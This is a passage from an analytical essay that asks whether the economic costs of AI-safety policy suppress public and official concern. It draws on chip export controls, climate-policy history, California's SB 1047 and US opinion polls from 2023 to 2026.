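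Nvidia (2025) reported the resulting $4.5 billion charge in its accounts for the quarter that ended in April. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. These lost sales total $10.5 billion, or roughly 2.6 percent of what the five largest US spenders invested in 2025. The total excludes the charge because much of the charge is the cost of chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold.

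These are large sums, but Nvidia was growing so fast that they barely slowed it. Its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, 69 percent higher than a year earlier, and it made a profit of $18.8 billion after the charge. It expected slightly higher revenue the next quarter despite losing the Chinese sales.

The effect on savings was easier to see, at least for a day. Nvidia's shares fell 6.9 percent on April 16, the day after it announced the expected charge, which reduced its market value of about $2.7 trillion by nearly $190 billion. Associated Press' *U.S. stocks drop as Nvidia slides* (2025) reported that the rival chipmaker AMD fell 7.3 percent and the S&P 500 fell 2.2 percent.

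But most of the fall in the wider market had other causes. Trump's trade war was disrupting companies' plans around the world, and losses accelerated that day after Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell repeated that the tariffs were larger than expected. Nvidia made up roughly 6 percent of the S&P 500, so its fall accounted for about 0.4 of the 2.2 percentage points the index lost. Someone with $50,000 in an S&P 500 index fund would have lost about $1,100 that day, about $200 of it because of Nvidia. A saver who looked up the reason would mostly have read about tariffs. By the end of June, Nvidia's shares were at a record high.

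Bivens assumes a wealth effect of 2 cents per dollar. At that rate, a lasting loss of $190 billion would have reduced spending by less than $4 billion a year, or about 0.01 percent of GDP.

### How the controls loosened and tightened again

In July 2025, three months after imposing the license requirement, the administration said it would let H20 sales to China resume. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there, and in January 2026 the government began reviewing applications one by one. AsiaOne attributes the H200 decision partly to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. Because a Taiwanese company makes the chips, the government could collect a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China.

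Officials then seemed eager to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the head of export controls pressed his staff to work faster. Records released by a House committee show licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped.

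By then the Chinese government was limiting sales more than the US government was. It wanted companies to use Chinese chips and withheld permission for large imports, so in November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Lost sales to China in 2026 are therefore a poor measure of what US policy cost.

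The US government tightened the controls again in mid-November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries, which the existing rules allowed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that foreign data centers serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries now have to identify who uses their chips. Exporters also need additional licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately, but companies with sales already under way had 90 days to obtain the licenses.

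This rule could be much more expensive than the one on the H20. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That would be by far the largest cost discussed here, equal to about 5 to 8 percent of the projected capital spending of the five largest US investors in 2026.

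The loss to the US economy would be smaller than the loss of revenue, because the chips are made in Taiwan. When Nvidia doesn't sell a chip, the United States mainly loses Nvidia's margin. The company's gross margin in early 2025 was about 71 percent, excluding the H20 charge. Applying that margin to the forecast gives a loss of $31 billion to $44 billion, or around 0.1 percent of GDP.

Even that assumes Nvidia could not sell the chips to anyone else. Colette Kress, then its acting chief executive, said overall revenue would not suffer because customers were already waiting for newer chips. That is plausible, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just risen 103 percent in a year (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*). If US companies buy the chips instead, the rule might speed up the American buildout.

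### Whether chip controls are AI-safety policy

Some people who worry about severe AI risk did want export controls for that reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that safety advocates had so far concentrated on policies that would reveal what was coming or make a quick response possible later. He lists chip export controls among these policies, alongside transparency laws, and writes that they were not enough but "felt like all that was possible".

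One can also reasonably argue that the controls themselves reduce AI risk. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, so restricting chips limits how many developers can build one. Having fewer developers at the frontier might make it easier to agree on limits, and a lead over China might give US companies time to be careful. The November rule, which labels the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models with them. Johnson links the controls to growing concern about AI-assisted hacking and the design of biological weapons.

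In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advised safety advocates to look for measures that reduce AI risk and also serve another of the government's goals. Chip controls could be such a measure, in which case a senator who supported them only because of China would still have voted for something that made AI safer.

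But officials mostly gave other reasons. Nvidia said the 2025 restrictions on its H20 chips reflected worries that the chips could be used in a supercomputer. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supported the restrictions, spoke of China's military and surveillance (Euronews, 2025). When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it cited national security and repeated the government's commitment to spreading American technology around the world (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The bureau did not ask US developers to test anything or to train their models more slowly.

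Trump's handling of the controls also looks like trade diplomacy. He loosened them after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and collected money from the sales. In November 2026 he suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against a company suspected of diverting chips to China because the secretary wanted to avoid a "blow up" between the two countries. A government that believed the chips could help cause a catastrophe would probably not license hundreds of thousands of them in return for a tariff.

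The theory of cost realization depends more on the reasons people heard than on the private motives of safety advocates. A voter who lost money on Nvidia shares in April 2025 would have learned that competing with China can be expensive. That voter would probably have concluded that AI is so valuable that America must keep it from a rival, which is nearly the opposite of concluding that making AI safe requires a sacrifice.

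The controls are therefore better described as national security policy with some support from people worried about AI risk. Someone who counts Chinese military use of AI as a severe AI harm could reasonably disagree. They would have a binding rule with the right purpose, but they would also need to show that ordinary people could feel its cost. The 2025 restrictions don't meet that condition, and the effects of the November rule were still mostly a forecast.

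### Clean air in 1972

When Downs wrote about pollution, the American public had real costs to consider. At the end of 1970, Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to require a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year. A manufacturer could be fined up to $10,000 for every car it sold in violation, well over twice the price of a typical new car. No company could treat such a fine as an ordinary business expense, whereas an AI developer could treat SB 53's fines that way.

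Most of the cost was still to come in 1972, and the government later postponed the deadlines, so neither public in this comparison had yet paid much. But Americans in 1972 could name the law, the date and the product that would become more expensive. They bought about ten million new cars a year, so the cost would reach people who had never thought about environmental policy.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law banning the release of models above a certain size after a fixed date unless they passed a difficult test. Customers might then not get a product they expected, and shareholders could tell which companies would lose revenue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead require a few rich companies to publish documents and file reports, many of which they were already producing.

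### Late 2026

By 2026 the federal government had become more willing to act on AI risk, but it had not yet imposed a costly AI-safety law. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, described the existing policy as "near-zero federal regulation". In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he points out that the leading companies were voluntarily holding back their most advanced models because they feared misuse. Withholding those models may have lost the companies more revenue than all the disclosure laws combined.

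Trump's executive order of June 2026 did not change this much. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step toward a larger role for government, but he also wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government to be able to block a release. If Congress gave the government that power and officials used it against a popular product, people might well notice. Anthropic had already supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei argued that it was time for binding safety standards. But his plan and the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models were both still proposals.

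The House had also passed a bill to extend the export controls to rented computing power, and senators were considering measures to track chips and press allies to adopt similar limits. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on December 4 that "the status quo is not coming back", even though Huang had by then returned to Nvidia. They were describing competition with China, and new chip laws would raise the same question about purpose as the old ones.

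The first step of the objection is therefore correct. By early December 2026, no binding rule aimed mainly at severe AI harm had imposed a cost that an ordinary American household could notice. This is clearest for 2024 and 2025, when alarm about AI risk was weakest. The November chip rule could become an exception only if it counts as safety policy and Nvidia fails to find other buyers.

That is a problem for the claim about voters, but not for the claim about officials, which predicts that such rules will be missing.

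## Whether a cost can be felt before a policy exists

Downs's theory allows people to become aware of a cost before any government has imposed it, contrary to the second step of the objection. In the passage reproduced in *Issue-attention cycle*, he writes of people realizing "how costly to themselves, a solution to the problem would be", which includes a solution Congress is only debating. Forecasts, advertisements and warnings from politicians might therefore be enough to make people aware of the cost.

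US climate policy is the closest test of whether people can feel a policy's cost before the policy exists. In 1997 and 2009, opponents told Americans what limits on greenhouse gases would cost them, and neither set of limits took effect in the United States. Pollsters asked about climate change throughout this period.

*The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) applies Downs's cycle to this kind of case. It places the third and fourth stages of the climate issue around 1989, when members of President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed an international treaty. Americans had paid nothing by then. But the debate that followed was about whether the world was warming, and the paper also attributes the loss of interest to the end of a drought and to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. It offers no evidence that the public had learned what a treaty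 would cost.

### The campaign against the Kyoto treaty

On July 25, 1997, more than four months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on a climate treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on what the United States should refuse to sign (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). *S. Res. 98* (U.S. Senate, 1997) opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or bind rich countries without also binding developing ones in the same period. Senators feared "significant job loss, trade disadvantages, increased energy and consumer costs". The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and President Clinton never sent senators the Kyoto treaty his government signed.

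Senators were thus reacting to the cost of an unfinished treaty. The vote is weaker evidence of fear for the economy than the margin suggests, because the resolution also appealed to senators who mainly objected to exempting China and India. Senators who wanted an inexpensive treaty that covered every country could also vote for the resolution.

That autumn, industry groups ran television advertisements about the cost. In one script, from the Climate Investigations Center's *Global Climate Information Project ClimateFacts.org 1997 TV Ads*, a narrator tells a man filling his tank that gasoline could go up by fifty cents a gallon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Global Warming Confusion* (1997) reported that a labor-management group from the mining industry predicted the loss of 1.5 million jobs. Environmental groups replied that moving to renewable energy would save each household $530 and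 create nearly 800,000 jobs, so voters heard forecasts that disagreed even on whether there would be a cost.

Krosnick and his colleagues could measure the effect because they had asked the same questions of 688 adults in September and early October and of another 725 between December and February. They found 12 television stories on global warming in the summer quarter and 224 in the autumn quarter. Between the two surveys, the share of people who said they had thought about the issue at least a moderate amount rose from 54 to 65 percent.

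Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming* reports that respondents' worry hardly changed during the debate, though they became slightly less willing to pay for a remedy themselves. The share who thought the world had been warming went from 77 to 79 percent, and the share who thought warming would be bad went from 61 to 58 percent, a change too small to mean much. The share willing to pay higher utility bills to reduce air pollution fell from 77 to 72 percent, while support for limiting pollution by businesses rose from 88 to 91 percent.

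The cost warnings may have had a somewhat larger effect than this, because the mining group published its forecast while the first interviews were under way. The Clinton administration was campaigning for the treaty at the same time, and most news stories included statements that global warming was real. The surveys therefore measure the combined effect of warnings about the danger and the cost, and Americans heard both kinds of warning about AI too.

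The national averages did not show how far the parties had moved apart. The share of strong Democrats who thought the world had been warming rose from 72 to 86 percent, while the share of strong Republicans barely changed (68 to 69 percent). The share of strong Republicans who expected future warming fell from 67 to 55 percent. The gap between the parties grew almost entirely among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, so it looks as though people with weak opinions were adopting those of politicians they trusted. The Republican drop could instead be solution aversion, meaning that Republicans doubted the problem because they disliked the treaty. That seems less likely, because people who had worked out what the treaty would cost and then rejected the danger would probably have claimed to know more about global warming.

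### What opponents said in 2009

The second test came closer to producing a law. The House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey, on June 26, 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change*. The bill would have set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold a tradable permit, or allowance, for each ton they emitted, a system known as cap and trade. It died in the Senate.

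The office of Eric Cantor, the second-ranking House Republican, called the proposal a "national energy tax" of up to $3,100, according to the fact-checking article *Cantor Sticking with $3,100 Cost Estimate* (2009). Republicans had based that figure on a 2007 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of an earlier proposal. One of the study's authors called the figure "simplistic and misleading" and put the cost closer to $800. Republicans kept using their figure after he told them it was wrong, according to PolitiFact's *GOP full of hot air about Obama's light switch tax* (2009).

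Official estimates were far lower:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Annual cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| Cantor's office | Based on an earlier proposal | Up to $3,100 |
| Coauthor of the MIT study | Based on the same earlier proposal | About $800 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Waxman-Markey in 2020, before counting money returned to households | $890 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Waxman-Markey in 2020, after counting it | $175 |
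| Environmental Protection Agency | Waxman-Markey in 2020 | $49 to $61 |

The figures of $890 and $175 come from a June 2009 analysis by the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's nonpartisan budget adviser. It estimated that companies would pass the price of allowances on to customers, at a total cost of about $110 billion a year. About $85 billion of that would return to Americans through rebates, returns on shares and government spending, and some smaller items would bring the net cost to $22 billion. The poorest fifth of households would gain about $40 a year on average, while the middle fifth would lose about $235. C2ES (2009), a climate policy institute, published the environmental agency's estimate alongside the budget office's figures.

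The difference between $890 and $175 resembles the difference between AI investment before and after subtracting imports. In both debates the smaller figure better measured what people stood to lose, though the larger one was easier to explain.

The low estimate left out the losses of workers and investors while the economy adjusted. The Congressional Budget Office expected many investors to share the stock losses, but thought unemployment would hit relatively few households and the communities they lived in. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *CBO Grossly Underestimates Cost of Cap and Trade* objected that the estimate also ignored the fall in GDP. In separate testimony, the budget office said the bill would leave GDP in 2020 between a quarter and three-quarters of a percent lower than it would be without the bill. Furman thinks the AI boom had added 0.6 percent to GDP by late 2026,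 so the threatened losses in the two cases are of similar size, although losing the AI boom would also hit share prices directly.

### How few people had heard of the bill

Unlike in 1997, Americans became less worried about climate change in these years, at about the time that opponents were telling them what a remedy would cost. The share of Gallup's respondents who worried about it "a great deal" fell from 41 percent in 2007 to 28 percent in 2010 (The Journalist's Resource). Aton (2020) reports in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* that the share who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose by 15 points over the same period, to nearly half. It did not return to its earlier level until 2016.

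But the cost of the bill can't explain much of this, because most people had not heard of the bill. In October 2009, after the House passed it, 55 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard nothing about cap and trade, and only 14 percent had heard a lot, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *Poll* (2009). In another Pew survey, cited in eWeek's *Global Warming a Cooling Concern for Americans, Report Finds*, 23 percent could say what sort of issue cap and trade dealt with.

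Pew Research Center found that people who had heard a lot about the bill opposed limits on carbon by two to one, while 58 percent of those who had heard nothing supported them. Learning the cost probably turned some people against the bill, but Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to have heard a lot about it, and many would have opposed it anyway. Opponents who had heard a lot made up no more than about 9 percent of the public. Half of all Americans favored making companies pay for their emissions even if energy prices went up, and 39 percent were against.

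Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) describes a sharp decline in that view over the previous year, but among Republicans the decline had begun earlier. The share of Republicans who saw solid evidence of rising temperatures fell from 62 percent in 2007 to 49 percent in April 2008 and 35 percent in October 2009. About half the fall came before Waxman-Markey existed. It also came before the worst of the financial crisis, which is a problem for one of the two main explanations researchers have proposed.

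### Recession or party leaders

Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the recession was largely responsible for the fall in belief in climate science. People who fear for their jobs have less attention and money to spare for a distant problem. *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal* (Benegal and Green, 2022) cites that work among studies finding that belief fell during recessions across party lines, both in the United States and in other countries. Conflict between American parties would not by itself explain the fall in other countries.

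Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz tested the idea using surveys that had questioned the same people in 2008 and 2011, so they could see whose views had changed. NCEL's *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics* gives the sample as 1,043. People whose area lost more jobs did not change their views more than others, as they should have if the recession had caused the decline. Aton reports that unemployment, falling house prices and people's own accounts of how the recession had affected them made no significant difference to their views on climate. People whose member of Congress had started voting against environmental measures were more likely to lose interest in climate policy.

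This is better evidence than national trends, where a recession and a political fight overlap and either could be the cause. But comparing hard-hit people with luckier ones would not reveal a fear that everybody had picked up from the national news. Fear of losing the AI boom would be that kind of fear, since few people could see the boom in their own town.

Other studies also point to politicians. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls and compared them with the political messages in news coverage. Skepticism about climate science rose and fell with what party leaders were saying, especially Democrats, whose support for the cause seems to have put Republican voters off it. That fits the early Republican decline better than Mildenberger's account, in which Republican leaders turned against climate policy between 2008 and 2009. A 2012 study by Robert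 Brulle and two colleagues, summarized by the Journalist's Resource, also found that leaders' cues were the strongest influence. In a later review, *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Benegal and Scruggs present economic risk as a complement to partisanship, a more modest claim than blaming the recession for most of the decline.

In the spring of 2019, Benegal and Green showed 2,008 Americans six climate policies, each with the party that backed it and an argument from the other side. They randomly varied whether the description gave no cost or a low, medium or high one. For four of the policies, the cost made no significant difference to support. Support for a fund to help communities cope with extreme weather fell from 52 to 41 percent when the cost was medium or high, whereas support for a carbon tax was slightly higher with a cost than without one. These costs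 may have mattered little to people because most were totals for a government program. A charge on their own electricity bill might have mattered more, as the 1997 surveys suggest.

If party leaders influence voters more than prices do, a threatened cost can still affect voters indirectly. Politicians turn against the policy because they fear the cost or see a political use for it. Their supporters then follow them, and some come to doubt the problem as well. These voters need to know their party's position, but not the size of the cost.

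### California's SB 1047

The nearest AI equivalent to Waxman-Markey is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state attorney general could have sued them. The bill went well beyond disclosure but was much less restrictive than a pause. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes it as a narrow intervention that imposed baseline documentation and review.

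Large parts of the industry fought the bill anyway. OpenAI argued that it would slow progress and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that companies could not avoid it by leaving, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Anthropic first opposed the bill, but after it was amended, told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

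On August 15, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that they were worried about "the effect this legislation could have on the innovation economy of California", a line that AI Now quotes. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, led the group. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill ill-informed.

Politicians who resisted the AI-safety bill on economic grounds feared losing an industry to other states or countries. They could hardly have argued that the national economy depended on AI, because AI's measured contribution to growth in 2024 was tiny and the claim did not reach the general press until a year later. Their resistance therefore began before the boom was a visible part of US growth. This supports Lindblom's point that officials respond to investment they expect. But it also suggests that the boom itself was not a major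 cause of their reluctance, since California had wanted to keep its technology companies for decades.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, he objected mainly to its design. He thought that because the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he began the message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curbing innovation. Earlier that month, he had told a technology conference that he was concerned about a "chilling effect", particularly on developers who share their models openly.

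AI Now is right that Newsom was under "immense pressure", but that doesn't settle why he vetoed the earlier bill. His stated objection to its size threshold was a reason to write a broader law, which would have cost the industry more. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applied mainly to the largest developers but left out the outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Since he accepted a size threshold in the cheaper law, cost probably mattered more to him than the veto message suggests. He had other reasons to prefer SB 53, though, including the advice of an expert group he had appointed after the veto.

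Legislators had heard the same warnings as Newsom but passed SB 1047 by wide margins, so the predicted cost did not frighten all officials equally. A governor has more reason to worry about companies leaving, since voters hold him responsible for the whole state's economy and he has to balance its budget.

### Whether Californians heard the warning

Polls during the fight give little sign that voters had felt the predicted harm. The AI Policy Institute found that Californians' support for the bill was 59 percent in early July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent in late August, when the industry's campaign was at its height. The institute favors regulation, and many respondents had probably never heard of the bill until the pollster described it. Still, support should not have risen if the public was coming to fear this harm.

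The California Chamber of Commerce got the opposite result by including the cost in the question. Its pollster told people that the bill could mean fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups and that companies might leave, taking jobs and investment with them. Only 28 percent then supported the bill, and 46 percent opposed it. The wording was so one-sided that the figures are weak evidence of what Californians thought, and it also mentioned a new regulatory agency and state bureaucrats, which would have put some people off regardless of cost. But the contrast suggests that support for an AI-safety law can weaken once someone mentions jobs.

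Neither group asked whether hearing about the cost made anyone less worried about AI, which is the most important question here. In the 1997 surveys, a warning about prices reduced people's willingness to pay but did not change their concern about the problem. An AI poll might well have shown the same.

The opponents of SB 1047 also had a harder message to get across than the opponents of the Kyoto treaty. Any driver can work out what an extra fifty cents on a gallon of gasoline would cost them. Voters would lose from a slower "innovation economy" only if they worked in technology or owned shares in it, and even then they would have had to guess how much they would lose.

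### Feared costs and paid costs

A law's expected cost can affect officials before the law exists. Senators set conditions on a treaty before its final terms were drafted, and Newsom stopped a bill before it had cost any company anything. Officials receive forecasts from lobbyists and have staff to read them, and they can respond to a forecast by taking no action.

Voters respond less to a forecast of costs than to costs they are already paying, because they have to hear the forecast and believe it. In 2009, most had heard nothing about cap and trade, even after months of debate over a law that would have affected every household. A forecast is also harder to believe when the other side offers a figure a tenth as large or promises savings. People who never follow politics still notice higher prices at the gas station, and they know what they paid regardless of what experts say.

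A feared cost is useful to opponents of a policy because nobody can check it. If Waxman-Markey had become law, Americans would eventually have found out whether it cost them $175 or $3,100, but it failed, so nobody could check the higher figure against actual electricity bills. Nobody can check predictions that a pause in AI development would wreck the economy, either. When people do pay a cost, they may find it tolerable, and paying it doesn't necessarily make them worry less about the problem. Concern about air pollution rose in the 1970s while the country was spending billions to clean it up.

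Given the climate evidence, a threatened cost could plausibly have made Americans less worried about AI only through party leaders. That would have required the parties to take clear and opposite sides on AI risk, as they did on climate. But in the fight over SB 1047, the bill's author, the governor who vetoed it and the eight members of Congress who objected to it were all Democrats.

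## Whether public worry fell or rose during the boom

Americans' fear that AI could wipe out humanity fell between 2023 and late 2024, then rose in 2025 while AI spending climbed steeply. The fall came too early for talk of economic dependence on AI to have started it. Broader worry about AI held steady on one long-running measure and dipped, then recovered, on another.

Comparable opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys give only a snapshot, according to Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. Pollsters have also asked about AI in general much more often than about severe harm. Someone who tells them that AI is bad for society may be thinking of homework or electricity bills rather than a catastrophe.

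### Attention to severe risk

Few people seem to have paid much attention to severe AI risk even when the warnings were new. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

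These figures hardly show attention rising, which is a problem for any theory about why it faded. But they leave out people who heard a warning on the news and never looked it up. Counting news stories, as Krosnick and his colleagues did for television reports on global warming, would be a better test of whether the media lost interest after 2023.

AI also ranked low when pollsters asked people to compare it with other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. In 2026 McGuire noted that AI did not appear in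 Gallup's latest list of the issues that mattered most to voters.

Public attention to AI had grown by the autumn of 2026, the year when the economy relied on AI most, although much of that attention went to data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue, and adds that nobody would have said so in 2024. The same month, Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) described the risk of AI escaping human control as "emerging as a more pressing concern". By then even the heads of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

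### Fear of extinction

The polling firm YouGov has the most useful series of polls on severe harm. In April 2023 it asked Americans how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" (YouGov 2023), and it repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more from 2025.

| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
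|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The fall of 10 points by the end of 2024 is too large to be chance. The 6-point rise in 2025 is less certain. If the March sample was about as large as the one in June, sampling error alone could have produced a difference of nearly 6 points. Concern about AI was also never exceptional. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people.

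In early 2026, a YouGov survey of 2,177 people found 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That wording includes technologies other than AI, so the figure may be higher than it would be for AI alone. The result is therefore consistent with a small fall in fear of AI after June 2025, and it gives no sign of a further rise by early 2026.

Fear of losing control of AI, a less extreme outcome than extinction, seems to have been steadier. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that about 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about it, with little change over time.

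### Broader worry and support for regulation

Pew Research Center asks each year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share then stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

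In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The two series can differ because a person who becomes more comfortable with AI may move from "more harm than good" to "equal amounts" and still be more concerned than excited.

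Worry about jobs rose the most. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. On a similar Pew question about the next 20 years, the share rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

Support for regulation is the hardest of the three to follow because pollsters have rarely repeated the same question. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. Most also rated growing the economy as highly important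 (Ortutay and Sanders), but they rated each goal separately rather than choosing between them.

People wanted more control over AI than they expected to get. In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds thought government policy would not ensure that AI was used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). This resembles the discouragement that Downs described, but it seems to come from distrust rather than cost. Large majorities in the same survey thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves, and AP-NORC found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

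### What happened when the dependence story spread

Fear of extinction was lowest at the end of 2024, about eight months before newspapers began reporting that AI was sustaining the economy, so those reports cannot have started the decline.

Shareholders had been making money from AI since 2023 and would have known it without news coverage, which could support the economic explanation. But most shares belong to the wealthiest tenth of households. If those households had been as fearful as everyone else in April 2023 and had then all stopped worrying, the national figure would have fallen by less than 5 points, about half the actual drop. Boredom explains the fall more easily, because the warnings of 2023 were startling when they were new and two years then passed without a catastrophe.

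If the story calmed people once it spread, worry should have fallen after the autumn of 2025. Gallup instead found that belief in AI's harm rose by 8 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, and Pew's measure of concern rose by 2 points, which could be chance. Two YouGov results point the other way. One is the 41 percent who feared extinction from a technology, and the other is the 43 percent who thought AI's effect on society was negative, down from 47 percent in June 2025. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

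Worry rose during this period, while the five largest US investors were on course to roughly double their capital spending, so any calming effect on voters was weak or absent. National averages can't rule out that worry would have risen even faster without the boom, particularly after Anthropic's Mythos model prompted alarm about hacking in 2026.

Other polls suggest why the claim that AI was holding up the economy had so little effect. In February 2026, 45 percent of respondents told YouGov (2026) that AI's overall effect on the economy would be mostly negative, 16 percent said mostly positive and 24 percent said equally positive and negative. These figures had not changed significantly since September 2025, although the claim had spread widely in between.

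Someone could believe those reports and still answer negatively, because the question is about AI's overall effect and many people expect AI to destroy jobs. But a voter who expects AI to damage the economy is unlikely to worry that a safety law will hurt it by slowing AI down.

### Who worried more

National averages might hide an effect of dependence on worry, so it is better to compare people. If dependence reduces worry, people who gain most from the boom should worry less than others, and the gap should have widened as the boom grew.

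The five-country survey behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that poorer people were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects, while optimism was concentrated among men and the better off. The paper explains that wealthier people tend to trust institutions because the system works for them, and that they see AI as part of that system. This explanation doesn't require an investment boom, and the survey covered Poland and France, where far less of the economy depended on AI than in the United States. A single survey also can't show whether the gap between rich and poor was widening.

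No poll here separates people who own AI shares from people who don't, but age is a rough substitute, because people in their fifties and early sixties have usually built up much more in retirement accounts than people in their twenties. Pew's figures for those who were more concerned than excited moved in opposite directions at those ages:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
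|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, whose retirement savings probably did very well out of AI shares in that period, and rose by 13 points among adults under 30. The claim about voters predicts this pattern, which is the best evidence for that claim in any of these polls.

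This is still weak evidence. People over 65 also own a lot of shares, and their concern was nearly the same in 2026 as in 2023. Excitement among those aged 50 to 64 barely changed, going from 7 to 8 percent, so most of the people who changed their answer chose the middle one. Younger people had a separate reason to become more worried, because they were starting careers while companies were blaming layoffs on AI. The question is also about AI in daily life, so a 60-year-old who has got used to chatbots might report less concern without having considered catastrophic risk or their pension.

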